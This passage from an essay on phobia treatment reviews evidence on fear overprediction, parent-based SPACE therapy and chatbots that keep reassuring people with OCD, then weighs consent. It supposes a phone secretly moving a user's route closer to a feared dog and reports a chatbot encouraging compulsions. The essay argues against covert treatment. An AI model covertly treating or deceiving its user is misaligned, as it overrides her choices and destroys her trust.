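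There is little evidence on relapse. *Treating Multiple Chemical Sensitivity as a Specific Phobia Using Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* cites a review that found the benefits of CBT for specific phobia lasted up to six months, but found too few good studies to judge what happened later. Öst's year-long follow-ups are encouraging, but they don't show whether three hours of treatment would free Ruth from fear for decades.

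### How much people overpredict their fear

People with phobias who refuse treatment do so because of the fear they expect to feel, and they tend to expect too much. Stanley Rachman and his colleagues studied this overprediction in the 1980s and found that people usually lowered their next prediction after an encounter that was less frightening than they expected, and raised it after one that was worse.

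*How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* gives a recent estimate of how much patients overpredict their fear. Patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of places that would be hard to escape from, rated their expected fear before tasks such as taking a bus, and their actual fear afterwards. On average they expected 6.07 and felt 4.70, so their predictions were about 29% too high. In the 241 usable reports from the first task, patients had expected too much fear in 127, the right amount in 97 and too little in 17.

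Patients' expected fear fell by 1.38 points over the exposures and their felt fear by 1.26, so they still overpredicted their fear by nearly as much as before.

If Ruth's error were the same size, she would feel about 62 when she predicted 80, which is still a lot of fear. These patients didn't have specific phobias, though, and they had all agreed to treatment. The average would also mislead a system about people who underpredict their fear, but it is a reasonable starting point until Ruth has some encounters of her own to compare.

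### Parents who stop helping with avoidance

Psychologists call it accommodation when other people help someone keep avoiding what they fear. A father might carry his daughter past every dog, or stop visiting an uncle who owns one. He does it because it calms her when she is distressed, which also makes it hard to stop.

*Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether treating only the parents would help the child. The study randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. In one, the children had CBT and their parents had no treatment. In the other, called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), therapists met only with the parents and taught them to accommodate less.

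*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes SPACE's 12 weekly sessions. Parents learn to acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope. They then choose one accommodation to reduce, explain the plan to the child in a letter, and stick to it. The father might write that he knows dogs are frightening, that he is sure his daughter can handle it, and that from Monday he will walk beside her instead of carrying her.

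The children did no worse with SPACE than with CBT, according to the parents, the children and independent evaluators. Medical Xpress' *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that 87.5% improved significantly with SPACE and 75.5% with CBT. The trial was designed to test whether SPACE was no worse, so the gap isn't good evidence that SPACE was better.

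Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE. This fits the idea that accommodation keeps children anxious, but there was no untreated group, so we can't tell how many children would have improved anyway. The children had several kinds of anxiety disorder, so the result may not apply equally to a fear of dogs. *Tele-SPACE* reports that accommodation and child anxiety also fell when 50 mothers took part in groups by video, but that study had no comparison group.

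When Ruth's phone plans a route without dogs, it accommodates her fear much as the father accommodates his daughter's by carrying her, except that fatigue doesn't limit how often the phone can do it.

### Chatbots that keep reassuring people

An assistant can also accommodate by answering questions. The best evidence for this concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts that relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be one of those acts. The answer brings brief relief, so the person learns to ask again when the doubt returns.

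*Reassurance Robots* (2026) examines online posts by people with OCD who use chatbots for reassurance. One person wrote that web searches are reassuring too, but ChatGPT goes into specifics and will answer anything, which makes it hard to stop. Another wrote that ChatGPT one day refused to give any more reassurance, and a third said a chatbot had encouraged compulsions. Because these people chose to post, their accounts show that such exchanges happen but not how often.

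Researchers are beginning to test more systematically how chatbots respond to requests for reassurance. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a simulated user with OCD repeatedly asks for guarantees that a feared outcome won't happen. The test is whether the chatbot keeps giving them or gently limits them and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty.

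*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* treats chatbots as a new source of accommodation and recommends that clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use, as they already ask about families. It proposes six strategies, including monitoring how much a patient uses AI and practising distress tolerance, but nobody has evaluated them.

Evidence about other anxious users is weaker. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people used chatbots mainly to regulate their emotions, ease acute discomfort and reflect. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that students who depended more on chatbots were also more anxious, but it surveyed them only once, so the anxiety may have come first. None of this shows that a chatbot's reassurance makes a phobia last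 longer. That is a plausible inference from the evidence on OCD and families, but someone should test it directly.

An assistant should not refuse every question about danger. A truthful answer may teach Ruth something the first time she asks whether small dogs often bite, but by the fortieth time it can only soothe her. The assistant could then respond as SPACE parents do, by acknowledging that she is worried and reminding her that she has coped with this street before.

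An assistant could also guide exposure. The digital-treatment analysis covered 168 trials across all eight disorders. For specific phobias it found an average benefit of 1.18 standard deviations, which held up in the most reliable trials alone. But automated treatment needn't involve a chatbot. In Freeman's program, an actor supplied the coach's voice and movements, and people worked through prepared tasks. Such results are weak evidence about a chatbot that composes its own replies, because it might reassure someone just when she is supposed to be testing a prediction. In Mokhtar (2026), people with OCD saw possible benefits in AI, such as monitoring symptoms, but worried about its accuracy and about losing human connection.

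### Adding up the distress

With exposure, Ruth accepts intense distress now in return for less later. If we again measure distress as a rating multiplied by minutes, we can roughly calculate when this is worthwhile.

Ruth's Sunday dread, at a rating of 20, came to 2,400. Suppose that in a typical week she also sees the terrier five times and crosses early, feeling fear at 40 for a minute each time, which adds 200. She also misses an afternoon in the park with her friend. If she would put up with an hour of fear at 10 to get that afternoon back, losing it adds another 600. Her phobia then reduces her welfare by 3,200 a week, or 160,000 in a year of 50 weeks.

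Treatment would cause her ten hours of dread beforehand at a rating of 40, which comes to 24,000. The three-hour session would add 14,400, on the pessimistic assumption that her rating stays at 80 throughout. The total is 38,400, as much distress as in 12 ordinary weeks.

If treatment has a 30% chance of removing the fear and otherwise does nothing, the result depends on how long the benefit lasts.

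| Duration of the benefit | Expected distress avoided | After subtracting the cost of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24,000 | −14,400 |
| 1 year | 48,000 | +9,600 |
| 10 years | 480,000 | +441,600 |

Treatment is a poor choice if the fear returns within six months and an excellent one if it stays away for ten years, but good evidence covers only about the first six months. This calculation leaves out partial improvement, which is probably common and would strengthen the case for treatment.

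The result also depends on how much worse intense fear is than mild fear. If a minute at 80 is ten times as bad as a minute at 20, rather than four times, the distress totals 36,000 for the session and 60,000 for the whole treatment. A benefit lasting a year would then no longer be enough to outweigh it. Correcting for overprediction lowers the total, but by less. If Ruth predicted the 80 and would really feel 62, the session's total would be about 11,200 instead of 14,400.

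For some people, treatment would cause more distress than it prevents, even if it were certain to work. Suppose a city dweller with a fear of snakes meets one python in ten years and spends three hours at a distress level of 90. His total distress is 16,200 (90 × 180 minutes), so a cure that caused 38,400 would leave him worse off.

People who lose more activity to a phobia have more to gain from help. *Large Group Exposure Treatment* cites a German survey in which men with a specific phobia missed an average of 4.2 working days a month and women 2.6, compared with 0.9 in the general population. Some of the people with phobias probably had other problems too, so the phobia may not explain the whole difference.

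Health economists might miss much of this. *Cost and effectiveness of one session treatment (OST)* compared the two treatments in ASPECT using quality-adjusted life years. The questionnaire used to calculate them has one item on anxiety and depression, with three possible answers. If Ruth's dread each Sunday were 10 instead of 20, she might well tick the same box.

### Asking before treating

Suppose treatment would clearly be better on balance, but Ruth refuses it. Her phone could still treat her without telling her, by moving her route two metres closer to the terrier each week. Each change might cause almost no distress, and after a year she might be walking past the dog.

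One reason not to do this is that it could fail badly. Exposure depends on the person's cooperation, because she has to stay when she wants to leave and give up the defences that make her feel safe. If Ruth discovered what the phone was doing, she could no longer trust any route it suggested, and might start to dread the whole walk.

The sum also depends on how much an afternoon in the park is worth to Ruth and how an hour of terror compares with a month of unease, which only she can judge. If she refuses treatment that comes out ahead in the sum, the phone may be using the wrong numbers.

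But the case for consent shouldn't depend entirely on the phone being wrong. Most people think an adult may refuse an operation that would do her good, because it is her body and she has to go through it. The same applies to three hours of terror. Even the volunteers in the neurofeedback experiments, who didn't know what they were being rewarded for, had agreed to take part. Someone can also want to lose a fear without agreeing to a particular treatment. Owen would take a pill tomorrow but might refuse a day in a flight simulator.

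The best argument against requiring consent is that the fear itself may cause the refusal. Ruth says no partly because she overestimates how distressing the session would be, and partly because thinking about it triggers the fear it is meant to cure. A system that accepts her answer seems to be treating her avoidance as a preference again, this time her avoidance of treatment. The people with the most to gain may also be the most likely to refuse, and after treatment, Ruth might be grateful that somebody had overruled her.

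This objection is serious, but most of it supports finding a better way to ask Ruth rather than going ahead without her consent. The phone can tell her that people often expect more fear than they feel, and by roughly how much. It can raise the subject on a calm evening rather than when a dog is in sight, suggest something small, such as watching the terrier from across the street for five minutes, and promise that she can stop whenever she likes. Nobody can know in advance whether she would be grateful after treatment, and if it failed, she would have been frightened against her will for no benefit.

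Consent is different for children because adults already make many decisions for them. In ASPECT, the researchers sought agreement from both parents and children, and 26 children later withdrew theirs. In SPACE, the parents can go ahead even if the child hates the plan. Although the child still bears the distress, this is easier to defend than forcing a child towards a dog, because the parents change only their own behaviour and tell the child first.

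An assistant doesn't have a parent's authority over an adult. If Ruth asks for a route without dogs, the assistant should give her one, and can tell her once that detours may help keep the fear going. If she wants it to stop reassuring her after the first answer, she can arrange that with it beforehand, so that she isn't suddenly cut off during a bad evening.

Some people will be too frightened to spend even five minutes across the street from a dog, and respecting their refusal may leave them with years of fear that treatment could have ended. The harm is greater for someone like Ben, who could miss a blood test that would have saved his life. A doctor has good reason to keep offering him help and to make it as easy as possible to accept. But if Ruth watches the terrier for five minutes, finds it less frightening than she expected and still doesn't want treatment, she has few mistaken expectations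 left for her phone to correct, and it should keep planning her detours.
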